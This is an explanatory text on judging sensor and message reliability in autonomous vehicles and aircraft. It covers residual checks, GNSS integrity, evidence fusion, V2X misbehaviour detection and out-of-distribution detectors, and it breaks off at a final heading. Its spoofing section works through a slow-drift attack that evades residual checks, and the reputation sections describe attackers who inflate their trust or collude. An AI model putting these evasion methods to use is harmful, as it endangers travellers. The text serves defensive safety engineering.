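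The more serious problem is that the prediction may be wrong. If a second vehicle cuts in 42 metres ahead of the car, the sensor correctly reads 42, but the residual is −8 and *d*² is again 16. The car rejects the reading and continues to act as if it had 50 metres of clear road. The test is most likely to discard good data when something surprising happens, which is when the car needs the data most. In Phoenix, Waymo's prediction of the pickup's path was wrong, so a check that relied on such a prediction could have made matters worse.

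The car eventually corrects its error, because its prediction becomes less certain while it rejects measurements. If *P* grows by 0.25 with each rejected reading, and the gap between prediction and measurement stays at 8 metres, *d*² falls below 6.63 at the 23rd reading after the first. At ten readings a second, that takes 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph would travel about 62 metres.

A better method is to keep the rejected readings and compare them. If their errors are independent, the probability of rejecting five good readings in a row is one in ten billion. Five consecutive readings near 42 metres therefore suggest that either the prediction is wrong or the sensor has a lasting fault. The system can't tell which from these readings alone, because a sensor stuck at 42 metres would produce the same pattern. A different kind of sensor can help if the system can weight each source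 correctly. Until the cause is clear, the car can slow down as if the shorter distance were correct. Slowing down does little harm if the sensor turns out to be faulty, but braking hard for every odd reading would bring back the problem of false alarms.

### When a position is good enough to act on

A reading can pass all of these tests for faults and still be too inaccurate for what the system is about to do. Pilots use satellite navigation to descend towards runways they cannot yet see, so it has the most developed method for dealing with this problem.

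A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. It needs four satellites to calculate its position in three dimensions and correct its own clock. With a fifth, it can check whether the distances are consistent. If one is wrong, the five usually won't fit a single position, and the residuals will be large. With a sixth, the receiver can often identify the faulty satellite and exclude it. Similarly, comparing two duplicate sensors can reveal a fault, and adding a third can show which sensor is faulty.

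To decide whether the position is good enough, the receiver calculates a *protection level*, a bound that the true position error should almost never exceed. It compares this with the *alert limit*, the largest error allowed for the manoeuvre. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft can continue. If it is above, the receiver warns the crew, even if the actual error is tiny.

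The *integrity risk* is the permitted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding that limit and the warning. Requirements become stricter as an aircraft gets closer to the ground.

In the simplest case, with no satellite faults and normally distributed errors, the protection level is a multiple of the standard deviation *σ* of the position error:

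protection level = *Kσ*

For a probability of one in ten million, *K* is about 5.33. Suppose an approach has a vertical alert limit of 30 metres. If *σ* is 4 metres, the protection level is about 21 metres, so the aircraft may continue. If poor satellite geometry raises *σ* to 7 metres, the protection level is about 37 metres, so the pilots must use another method or abandon the approach. A real receiver also has to allow for a satellite fault that its consistency check has missed, which makes the protection level larger.

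The true error and the warning can combine in four ways:

| True error | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Within the alert limit | Normal operation | False alarm: the aircraft may abandon a safe approach |
| Beyond the alert limit | Missed error: the crew follows a dangerously wrong position | Correct alarm: the crew can act if it comes within the time to alert |

A warning that comes too late counts as a miss. The receiver cannot measure the true error, so it cannot determine which row of the table applies. Its designers must trade off misses against false alarms, and a receiver set too cautiously would be unavailable much of the time.

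The same approach would suit other machines. A delivery robot whose position estimate is accurate to within 2 metres can safely cross an empty car park but cannot keep to a narrow pavement, which leaves less room for error. Few robots can calculate such a bound with as much confidence as an aviation receiver, though. Engineers have spent decades studying how satellite signals go wrong, but nobody has a comparable error model for a camera on an unfamiliar street.

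### Jamming and spoofing

A protection level is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and one of them is that the signals come from satellites. Jamming drowns out the signals with radio noise. Spoofing replaces them with fake ones that make the receiver calculate a false position or time. Both are fairly easy because the genuine signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres.

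The problem has become routine in some regions. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day, many of them near conflict zones in the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. According to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), Finland had 421 reports of interference in the first two months of 2026, or about 210 a month, up from an average of 142 a month in 2025 (1,704 in total).

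Interference also occurs in places where it is less common. In November 2026, around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for about twenty minutes (IO+, *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*, 2026). Air traffic control thought jamming was the likely cause. Seven of the aircraft were bound for Schiphol Airport and landed safely using other navigation systems.

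Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, since the receiver loses its position or reports a poor one. A spoofed receiver can keep reporting a precise but wrong position. If the counterfeit signals are consistent with one another, the residuals stay small, the protection level stays low, and the receiver gives no warning.

The false position then spreads to other equipment. Hunt describes maps that shift by miles, and warnings to pull up in aircraft at a safe altitude. GPS also feeds aircraft clocks and weather radar, so an attacker's single false signal can cause a common-cause failure, disturbing several instruments that a pilot might otherwise check against each other. Some effects can outlast the interference, and Mondo reports advice to reset all systems after an affected flight to clear corrupted data from their memory.

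Receivers can check signals for signs of spoofing. Counterfeit signals are often stronger than real ones, so a sudden rise in power is suspicious. A jump in the receiver's clock is also suspicious. A receiver with several antennas can detect when signals all come from one direction, as they do from a single transmitter, instead of from all over the sky, as genuine signals do. Some satellite systems, including Europe's Galileo, add a cryptographic signature to their navigation messages. This makes a forged message easy to recognise, but an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

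Another defence is to compare the satellite position with one from an inertial navigation system, which measures the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and needs no outside signal. This comparison immediately exposes a sudden jump of several miles. But an attacker can evade it by moving the false position slowly, so that each reading passes and pulls the system's estimate a little further off course.

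With the car example's illustrative variances of 1 for the prediction and 3 for the sensor, a system that weights the two optimally corrects its estimate by a quarter of each residual. If the attacker shifts the reported position by a further 0.25 metres with each reading, the average residual settles at 1 metre, far below the rejection limit of about 5.1 metres. The system would reject about 2 per cent of readings instead of the normal 1 per cent. At ten readings a second, the estimate would be almost 150 metres wrong after one minute.

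Testing many readings together would expose the attack, because random residuals cancel out over time, while these all lean the same way. The average of 100 independent residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.2 metres here, so a steady residual of 1 metre is five standard deviations from zero. Collecting the data takes ten seconds, by which time the position is already about 25 metres off. A slower attack would take longer to detect but would do less harm per second. The system can limit the damage by keeping a separate inertial estimate that it never corrects with satellite data, although that estimate drifts and becomes less useful as the flight goes on.

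Aircraft crews who lose GPS have more to fall back on than many autonomous machines do: radar, inertial navigation and ground-based transmitters. A small drone's only backup may be a cheap inertial sensor, whose estimate drifts quickly. Crews can still struggle without GPS. An Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan on Christmas Day 2024, killing 38 people, after its pilots lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings while trying to land in fog. According to Mondo, interference was not the primary cause, but it prevented them from landing at their planned airport.

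False warnings also change how people treat true ones. Some pilots now silence the terrain alarm when they suspect spoofing, and Ron Hay, the president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that he feared crews would lose trust in critical safety systems. Software that learned to ignore a frequently wrong alarm would also risk ignoring a true one. Silencing the alarm is reasonable only if the crew or software has another reliable way to determine the aircraft's height above the ground.

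## Weighing sources that disagree

A system with two ways to determine its height still has to decide how much weight to give each one. The standard method is Bayes' rule. The system starts with the odds that something is true and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each report it receives. This ratio is the probability of getting the report if the thing is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the thing is false:

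posterior odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Suppose a car puts the chance of an obstacle around the next bend at 10 per cent. Two vehicles ahead then send warnings. Each would send a warning 90 per cent of the time if there were an obstacle and 10 per cent of the time if there were not, so each warning multiplies the odds by 9. The first raises the probability from 10 to 50 per cent, and the second to 90 per cent.

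The second step assumes that the two vehicles make mistakes independently. But suppose they run the same software, which sometimes mistakes steam from a manhole for a solid object. On a clear road, steam makes both vehicles send a warning 5 per cent of the time, and the rest of their false warnings are independent. The probability of two false warnings is then about 5.3 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent it would be if all their mistakes were independent. This makes the correct probability of an obstacle 63 per cent, but the car calculates 90 per cent. If the second vehicle only relayed the first one's warning, the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent.

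Treating correlated errors as independent also makes measurements look too precise. If two sensors have the same error variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2. For example, if the variance is 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the average has a variance of 3, but a system that assumes independence would calculate 2. When engineers don't know the correlation, they can use covariance intersection, a cautious method that would leave the variance at 4 in this example.

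A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, as with the two cars that each gave a pedestrian a 50 per cent chance of stepping out. A Bayesian system can tell evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence by storing a distribution of possible probabilities. Two other theories represent ignorance explicitly.

### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's doctors

In Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced and Glenn Shafer developed, a source can give weight, or *mass*, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* gives the example of a doctor considering four causes of jaundice: hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone and pancreatic cancer. A test may point to a problem inside the liver, which supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" without favouring either. Mass on the full set of four represents the doctor's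 ignorance about which one is the cause.

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses in pairs and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common. The rule discards their total, *K*, and scales up the rest:

*m*(*X*) = Σ *m*₁(*Y*)*m*₂(*Z*) / (1 − *K*), summed over all pairs where *Y* ∩ *Z* = *X*

The best-known objection comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, who discussed the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). As *Zadeh Example* describes the case, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.0001. The rest is conflict, so *K* is 0.9999. The rule divides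 0.0001 by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.0001. This makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely, and the result would be the same if each had given it one chance in a million.

One defence is that this answer is correct for the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are completely reliable and the patient has only one of the three diseases, only the tumour remains. Bayes' rule, applied to the same figures with equal prior odds, also makes the tumour certain. On this view, the mistake is to treat a fallible source as completely reliable.

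*Discounting* corrects this by moving some of each source's mass to the full set before combining the sources. A small discount is enough to remove the absurd result. If the system allows a 1 per cent chance that each doctor is unreliable, Dempster's rule gives 0.490 to meningitis, 0.490 to concussion, 0.015 to the tumour and 0.005 to the full set.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting helps, but that Dempster's rule remains unsound when conflict stays high. It also rejects ignoring the result whenever conflict passes some threshold, because nobody can justify accepting it at 0.6999 and refusing it at 0.7001. Haenni instead responds to Zadeh's example by allowing the patient to have more than one disease, but *DSmT* objects that this changes the example instead of solving it.

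Other researchers proposed rules that handle the conflict differently. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of them on a milder version of the example that uses 0.9 and 0.1. The table applies them to the original figures, using a version of the last rule that treats each conflicting pair separately.

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded, with the rest scaled up | Tumour 1 |
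| Smets | Left on the empty set, outside the listed diseases | None of the three 0.9999; tumour 0.0001 |
| Yager | Moved to the full set | Any of the three 0.9999; tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moved to "one or the other" for each pair | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801; meningitis or tumour 0.0099; concussion or tumour 0.0099; tumour 0.0001 |
| Proportional redistribution | Split within each pair in proportion to the masses | Meningitis 0.4999; concussion 0.4999; tumour 0.0003 |

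Proportional redistribution makes the two main diagnoses evenly balanced, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance about the diagnosis. Smets' rule allows for a disease that neither doctor listed, which makes it attractive for unknown situations. If a camera and a radar strongly disagree about an object, it may be something the designers left off the list, or it may equally be an ordinary car seen through a dirty lens. The masses alone do not show why the sources disagree, so choosing a rule amounts to guessing the cause.

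Dempster's rule does not solve the problem of shared faults either. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), it applies to independent and equally reliable sources. If two sources each assign a belief of 0.8 to an obstacle and 0.2 to the full set of possibilities, the rule gives a combined belief of 0.96 in the obstacle, even if one source is a copy of the other.

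### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, expresses an opinion about a statement as three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. A system can calculate them by counting *r* pieces of evidence for the statement and *s* against it:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*),  *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*),  *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

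*W* is usually 2. A car has the opinion (0, 0, 1) about the honesty of a sender it has never dealt with. After 50 true messages and 50 false ones, the opinion is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). *PaTAS* (2025) turns an opinion into an ordinary probability by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief, *b* + *au*, where *a* is the probability before any evidence. If *a* is 0.5, both opinions give 50 per cent, but new messages will change the first quickly and the second very little.

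*Trust discounting* adjusts a report for the reliability of its source. In the simplest form, the system multiplies belief and disbelief by its trust in the source and adds the remainder to the uncertainty. For example, a report of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from a source trusted at 0.5 becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). If the report also came through an intermediary trusted at 0.5, it would become (0.2, 0.025, 0.775). A report from a source the system doesn't trust at all becomes (0, 0, 1) rather than its opposite, because an unreliable source may still be right.

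The system must then choose how to combine opinions. Suppose it receives two reports that are both (0.4, 0.05, 0.55) after discounting. *Cumulative* fusion treats them as independent evidence and gives about (0.55, 0.07, 0.38). *Averaging* fusion, which is meant for dependent sources, leaves them at (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). The designers still have to know whether the sources are independent.

Subjective logic and Bayesian methods can both distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, because an opinion about a yes-or-no statement in subjective logic corresponds to a beta distribution, a standard Bayesian distribution. Subjective logic also offers ready-made operations for discounting and fusing opinions. In *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, prefers subjective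 logic to the alternatives, partly because it says Bayesian methods struggle with conflicting opinions from several parties. This reason overstates the difference between the two methods. *Subjective logic reasoning* adds that connected cars often have to judge a source quickly, from a few measurements that may contradict each other.

### A genuine signature on a false message

Vehicles can already warn each other by radio about hard braking, accidents or blocked roads. A cryptographic signature shows which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* that signatures keep out only attackers without valid keys. A correctly signed message can still be false because an insider with a valid key lied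 or because a car's sensor is broken. *Misbehaviour detection* looks for both kinds of false message. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, defines misbehaviour as incorrect information about movement in a message, whether intentional or not.

The simplest tests of a message resemble those for a single sensor. The consultancy msg, in *establishing safety and trust in the v2x ecosystem*, suggests rejecting speeds above 400 km/h and 90-degree changes of direction within milliseconds. A receiver can also compare messages with maps and with what its own sensors detect. The sensor comparison is the most independent check, but it is least available for the most useful warnings, which are about obstacles the car cannot yet see.

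A true message can also mislead. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and so do some aircraft. In an early Royal Navy trial, an autonomous vessel crossing an empty stretch of the Solent on a clear day stopped abruptly. Moments later, a coastguard helicopter flew past its bow at 100 knots, 100 feet up. Frazer-Nash's *Trustworthy AI* explains that the vessel had treated the helicopter's AIS signal as coming from something on the water. Giving way would probably have been right if the signal had come from a boat at that speed. Checking the speed against a road-traffic limit of 400 km/h would not have flagged the signal, because 100 knots is only 185 km/h. A limit suited to ships would have flagged it, but the vessel would still have needed to work out that the sender was flying.

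### Reputation, distance and age

Vehicles can record which senders were right before. An attacker can exploit this by reporting potholes and light traffic honestly to build a good reputation and then lying about an accident outside a school. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, designed a reputation system that punishes false reports more heavily when the event is serious or in a critical place. It combines feedback from different vehicles using Yager's rule so that good and bad ratings can still change. Under Dempster's rule, a vehicle whose trust had reached exactly 1 would keep it unless the new evidence was also absolutely certain.

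In simulations where up to 25 per cent of vehicles were attackers, IPEK wrongly flagged between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. Two older methods wrongly flagged 7.8 to 49.7 per cent and 26.0 to 41.4 per cent. All three failed once more than about a third of vehicles were attackers who colluded on both their reports and their ratings of other vehicles. Attackers can then outvote honest witnesses locally and make them look suspicious.

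A good reputation does not make an old report current. In *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), Abasıkeleş-Turgut built a second system, CREST, which weights each report by three factors:

weight = trust × (1 − distance/250 m) × (1 − age/age limit)

The distance is between the reporting vehicle and the event. Suppose a vehicle trusted at 0.8 reports a hazard from 100 metres away, and its report is 17 seconds old with an age limit of 68 seconds. In this illustration, the distance factor is 0.6 and the age factor is 0.75, so the report's weight is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36. The receiving car combines all reports with Yager's rule and subtracts the mass for "no hazard" from the mass for "hazard". It decides if the difference is at least 0.10 in either direction and otherwise waits for more reports. This report is enough on its own, but an opposing report with a weight of 0.30 would reduce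 the difference to 0.06 and make the car wait.

Under Yager's rule, the result depends on the order of the reports. If three reports each have a weight of 0.5, and two confirm a hazard while one denies it, belief in the hazard exceeds belief against it by 0.25 when the denial comes last but by 0.375 when it comes second. CREST combines reports in the order the car first heard from each sender. It keeps only the latest report from each one, so a vehicle cannot gain influence by repeating itself. Without this limit, an emergency-braking warning repeated every 100 milliseconds could count as ten pieces of evidence a second.

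Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested CREST in a simulated street grid, two kilometres on each side, under 14 kinds of attack and with 10 to 40 per cent attackers. It made the wrong decision in 5.1 per cent of the cases where a car had received at least one report, against 16.2 and 10.6 per cent for two earlier systems. In another 5.7 per cent, CREST was still undecided when the car reached the event. The error rate does not count these cases, which flatters a system that can abstain, so the study also measured what happened to the cars:

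| System and policy for undecided cars | Hazards missed | Unnecessary detours |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, keep going | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| CREST, follow the stronger side | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| CREST, always detour | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| HTEMD, an earlier system that always decides | 21.0% | 10.7% |
| TCEMD, an earlier system that always decides | 13.5% | 13.3% |

Waiting therefore helps only if there is a sensible plan for cars that run out of time. When undecided cars kept going, CREST missed more hazards than TCEMD. To isolate the effect of waiting, the study also ran CREST with the same reports and trust scores but forced it to decide at once. Its error rate was 7.2 per cent, up from 4.7 per cent when it could wait. The waiting zone was only 75 metres deep, which a car at 50 km/h would cross in about five seconds.

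CREST's weighting also let attackers give their lies more weight by claiming to be close to the event. When 25 per cent of vehicles did this, CREST missed 12.7 per cent of hazards even when undecided cars followed the stronger side, while TCEMD, which ignores distance, missed 11.6 per cent. An optional check compares the claimed position with the strength of the radio signal. Trust scores also limit the damage, because no report can shift the difference by more than its weight. Reversing a firm decision takes a combined weight of at least 0.20, or at least four attackers if each has a trust of 0.05. But vehicles start with a trust of 0.5, so one newcomer could reverse a narrow decision. The simulation also assumed that every radio message within range arrived, whereas real messages can be lost.

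### How much trust is enough to brake

A car needs stronger evidence to brake hard than to warn its driver. The EU-funded CONNECT project developed a way to make this distinction. According to CORDIS's *Trustworthy data is key to rolling out automated vehicles*, the project's software determines where data came from and whether anyone has altered them, and keeps checking that they are plausible and consistent. It also assesses the sensors and software that produced them.

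5GAA builds on this work by comparing the *actual* trustworthiness level, which the car calculates as it drives, with the level *required* for a possible action. The required level sets a minimum belief, a maximum disbelief and a maximum uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency braking requires at least 0.7 belief, at most 0.1 disbelief and at most 0.2 uncertainty. The earlier report of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would pass if the car fully trusted its source. After discounting to (0.4, 0.05, 0.55), it would fail on belief and uncertainty, though it might still justify a warning to the driver. In 5GAA's example, a single emergency message is not enough for a full stop. The car also uses the other vehicle's routine movement messages and data from its own sensors.

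In *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust*, Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype of CONNECT's approach in simulated cooperative cruise control, where cars use each other's data to keep their distance. They injected false data in three ways, and found that combining evidence from several security mechanisms led to 86 per cent fewer crashes than relying on one, such as misbehaviour detection. This is good evidence for using different kinds of checks, at least against these attacks. The simulation does not show how often such a car would crash on a real road, or how it would cope with an attack that defeated several mechanisms at once.

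5GAA says that CONNECT has thoroughly validated the method of setting required trust levels for security, but that using it for safety needs further study. Engineers also have to set those levels during design, based on the attacks and hazards they can predict. The car can update its trust in a warning from moment to moment, but it compares that trust with the required level set during design.

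## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Developers of machine-learning systems can add a check that measures how much a new input differs from the training data and flags very different inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD). The check doesn't need a list of predicted hazards. A good one might have flagged Volvo's kangaroos as unfamiliar.

### How the world moves away from the data

A model learns from inputs paired with correct answers, and either can change after training. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each one stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that learned from daytime images and then flies at night. In a *label shift*, the mix of answers changes, as when developers use a pedestrian detector in a country where more people walk.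 In a *concept shift*, the same input has a different correct answer. For example, as the drone's motors wear out, the same command moves it differently, so its learned model of flight becomes wrong.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* given *x*) |
| Label | *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x* given *y*) |
| Concept | *p*(*y* given *x*) | *p*(*x*) |

A detector that examines one input at a time can identify a covariate shift but not a pure concept shift, because in a concept shift the inputs look exactly as they did before. In a label shift, each pedestrian still looks familiar, and only the number of pedestrians is unusual. Researchers call the arrival of a new kind of object, such as the kangaroo, a *semantic shift*. A detector may be able to identify this shift because it brings new inputs as well as a new label.

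An unfamiliar input need not lie outside the operating limits. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the operational design domain (ODD) as a region within the whole world, and the part that the model has learned as a smaller region within the ODD. The learned region also has holes in it. Their example is a car that reads traffic signs:

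| Where the input lies | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for Europe | The developers did not design the car for it |
| Inside the ODD, outside the learned region | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Too little data |
| In a hole in the learned region | A sign that the model failed to learn | Training settings chosen for the best overall score |

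The car can rule out Chinese signs by confirming that it is in Europe. That check does not help with the rare sign, because the car is where it should be. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might catch the rare sign, because the sign looks unlike most of the training images. The sign in the hole is harder to catch if it resembles images that the model handles well.

### Detectors inside and around the model

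Hodge and colleagues call a detector a *filter* if it is part of the model and uses the model's own features, and a *wrapper* if it is a separate algorithm placed around the model. A filter needs little extra computation, but if the model's features do not distinguish a kangaroo from a deer, the filter cannot distinguish them either, so the model and its safeguard share the same weakness. A wrapper can be more independent of the model, and developers can tailor it to find familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. However, it takes more computation and often works with only one model.

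Many filters start from the *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest detector takes the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags an input if it is low:

MSP = max over *k* of exp(*f*ₖ) / Σ exp(*f*ᵢ)

Low confidence can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar, because an unfamiliar object should not fit any class well. But a classifier can also be confident when no class fits, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 per cent. They still found confidence useful, because it tended to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly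 classified ones.

The *energy* score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

*E* = −log Σ exp(*f*ᵢ)

Suppose a classifier gives one image logits of 10, 4 and 3 for car, lorry and bicycle, and gives another image 6, 0 and −1. The differences between the logits are the same, so both images have a maximum softmax probability of 99.7 per cent, but their energies are −10.0 and −6.0. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so familiar inputs tend to have low energy, and the detector flags inputs with high energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example, in which a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

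A third score ignores the logits and uses the features in the network's last layer before classification. Developers record the average feature vector **μ** of each class in the training data and the matrix **Σ** of how the features vary together. For a new input with features **z**, the detector calculates the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

*d*² = min over classes *c* of (**z** − **μ**_c)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**z** − **μ**_c)

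This calculation is the same as the test for a suspicious sensor reading, but uses a class average instead of the prediction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) combines such distances from several layers of the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the plain distance depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, so the detector missed unfamiliar images with short vectors. Scaling all vectors to the same length before measuring the distance improved detection considerably.

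### Reconstruction and foundation models

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If developers train it only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The detector measures the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and flags the image if this *reconstruction error* is large. The method needs no class labels, but it misses unfamiliar images that the network rebuilds well, a particular risk with simple images such as a plain wall.

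Newer detectors use foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets. A vision-language model such as CLIP places images and text in a common space, where a picture of a deer lies close to the word "deer". A detector can compare a new image with the names of the known classes and also with a long list of *negative labels*, the names of other things. If *a* measures the similarity between the image and a name, the score is:

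score = Σ *a*(known names) / [Σ *a*(known names) + Σ *a*(negative labels)]

A low score means the image matches something outside the known classes. The usual formula for *a* is exp(similarity/0.01), which greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a picture of a kangaroo has a similarity of 0.25 to "deer" and 0.30 to "kangaroo". If "kangaroo" is on the negative list, the score is below 0.01 and the detector flags the picture. If the closest negative label is "sofa", with a similarity of 0.15, the score is above 0.999 and the detector accepts the picture as a deer. The detector can flag kangaroos without having any pictures of them, but only if its negative list includes "kangaroo" or a similar word.

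*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting unfamiliar text that compares how likely the text is under a language model before and after developers fine-tune the model for a task. If fine-tuning has made the text much more likely, the text probably resembles the task's data.

### What current benchmarks show

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. They then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. They call this share the false positive rate, but for a safety monitor it is the rate of misses. In 2020, Liu and colleagues reduced the average miss rate from 51 to 33 per cent on one small-image benchmark by replacing the softmax score with an energy score.

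How well current detectors work depends greatly on how unfamiliar the images are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 15 sets of unfamiliar images, using a strong classifier trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the lowest miss rate on five of the sets. ViM, NECO and NAC are further scores based on the network's internal signals.

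| Unfamiliar images | Best detector | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would perform in practice, because the researchers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results. A car's developers have to choose one before they know what the car will encounter.

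Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They are hard because they misled human labellers. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed or a near-identical instrument. A car may be able to treat many such relatives the same way, so a miss in this test is not always dangerous.

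Vision-language models did better on these pictures when Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list 20 close relatives of every known class as negative labels, but the best combination still missed 51 per cent. When they gave the same vision-language model the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it missed 6 per cent. The model could therefore tell the objects apart, and the main weakness was the list.

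Other recent results show that near inputs are harder to detect than far ones. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 61 per cent of the NINCO images but only 18 per cent of a set of textures. Foundation models also make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, was 87 per cent accurate on familiar images, 75 per cent on one unfamiliar set and 59 per cent on another.

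### When almost every alarm is false

Novel objects are rare, so even a detector far better than these can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a camera records 36,000 frames an hour and one frame in 10,000 shows a novel object. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the novel frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others, it gives about 3.4 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones an hour, so only about one alarm in 500 is correct.

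A benchmark that mixes familiar and unfamiliar images in similar numbers hides this problem, and so does the AUROC, a common measure. The AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so it stays the same however rare unfamiliar images are. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that it is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other.

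An unfamiliar object usually stays in view for more than one frame, so the system could reduce false alarms by waiting for five alarms in a row. If the errors in different frames are independent, this cuts false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about one every 90 hours. An object in view for two seconds, or 20 frames, would still trigger the alarm more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but with a delay of at least half a second.

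Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, though. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers shuffle training images from many trips, while a car on one trip may encounter only one kind of weather. Low sun or an odd-looking building can cause a false alarm in every frame for several seconds. If the 1,800 false alarms come in unbroken bursts of 20, there are 90 bursts an hour, and all of them pass the five-frame rule. If novel objects also stay in view for 20 frames, the car encounters one about every five and a half hours. That makes roughly 500 false bursts for every novel object, so the rule does not improve the ratio.

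More careful tests combine degrees of surprise instead of counting alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe a method that tests successive windows of data and merges the results with Fisher's method. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of a result at least as odd as the one in window *i* when the data are familiar, the combined score is:

*X* = −2 Σ log *p*ᵢ

A single window with a *p* of 0.1 is unremarkable, but four of them together give an *X* of 18.4, which independent windows of familiar data would reach less than 2 per cent of the time. This calculation also assumes independence, so developers need to set the threshold for overlapping windows using real sequences.

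A different remedy is to test the whole situation. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) considers a component intended for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside its intended scope occur because the vehicle is abroad, and a location check detects 99 per cent of those, the check alone catches 49.5 per cent of out-of-scope uses. Developers can support such an estimate with data on where vehicles go. A general novelty detector is harder to assess because, although developers can measure its false alarms on familiar data, nobody has a representative sample of unknown inputs for measuring how many it misses.

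Knowing the situation also makes the frame-by-frame alarms more informative. By Bayes' rule, each alarm in the camera example multiplies the odds that the frame is novel by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If one frame in 100 is novel outside the car's mapped area, about one alarm in six there is real, instead of one in 500. The system could respond to alarms there and only record them on familiar roads, but it would then react too slowly to novel objects on those roads.

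### What theory allows

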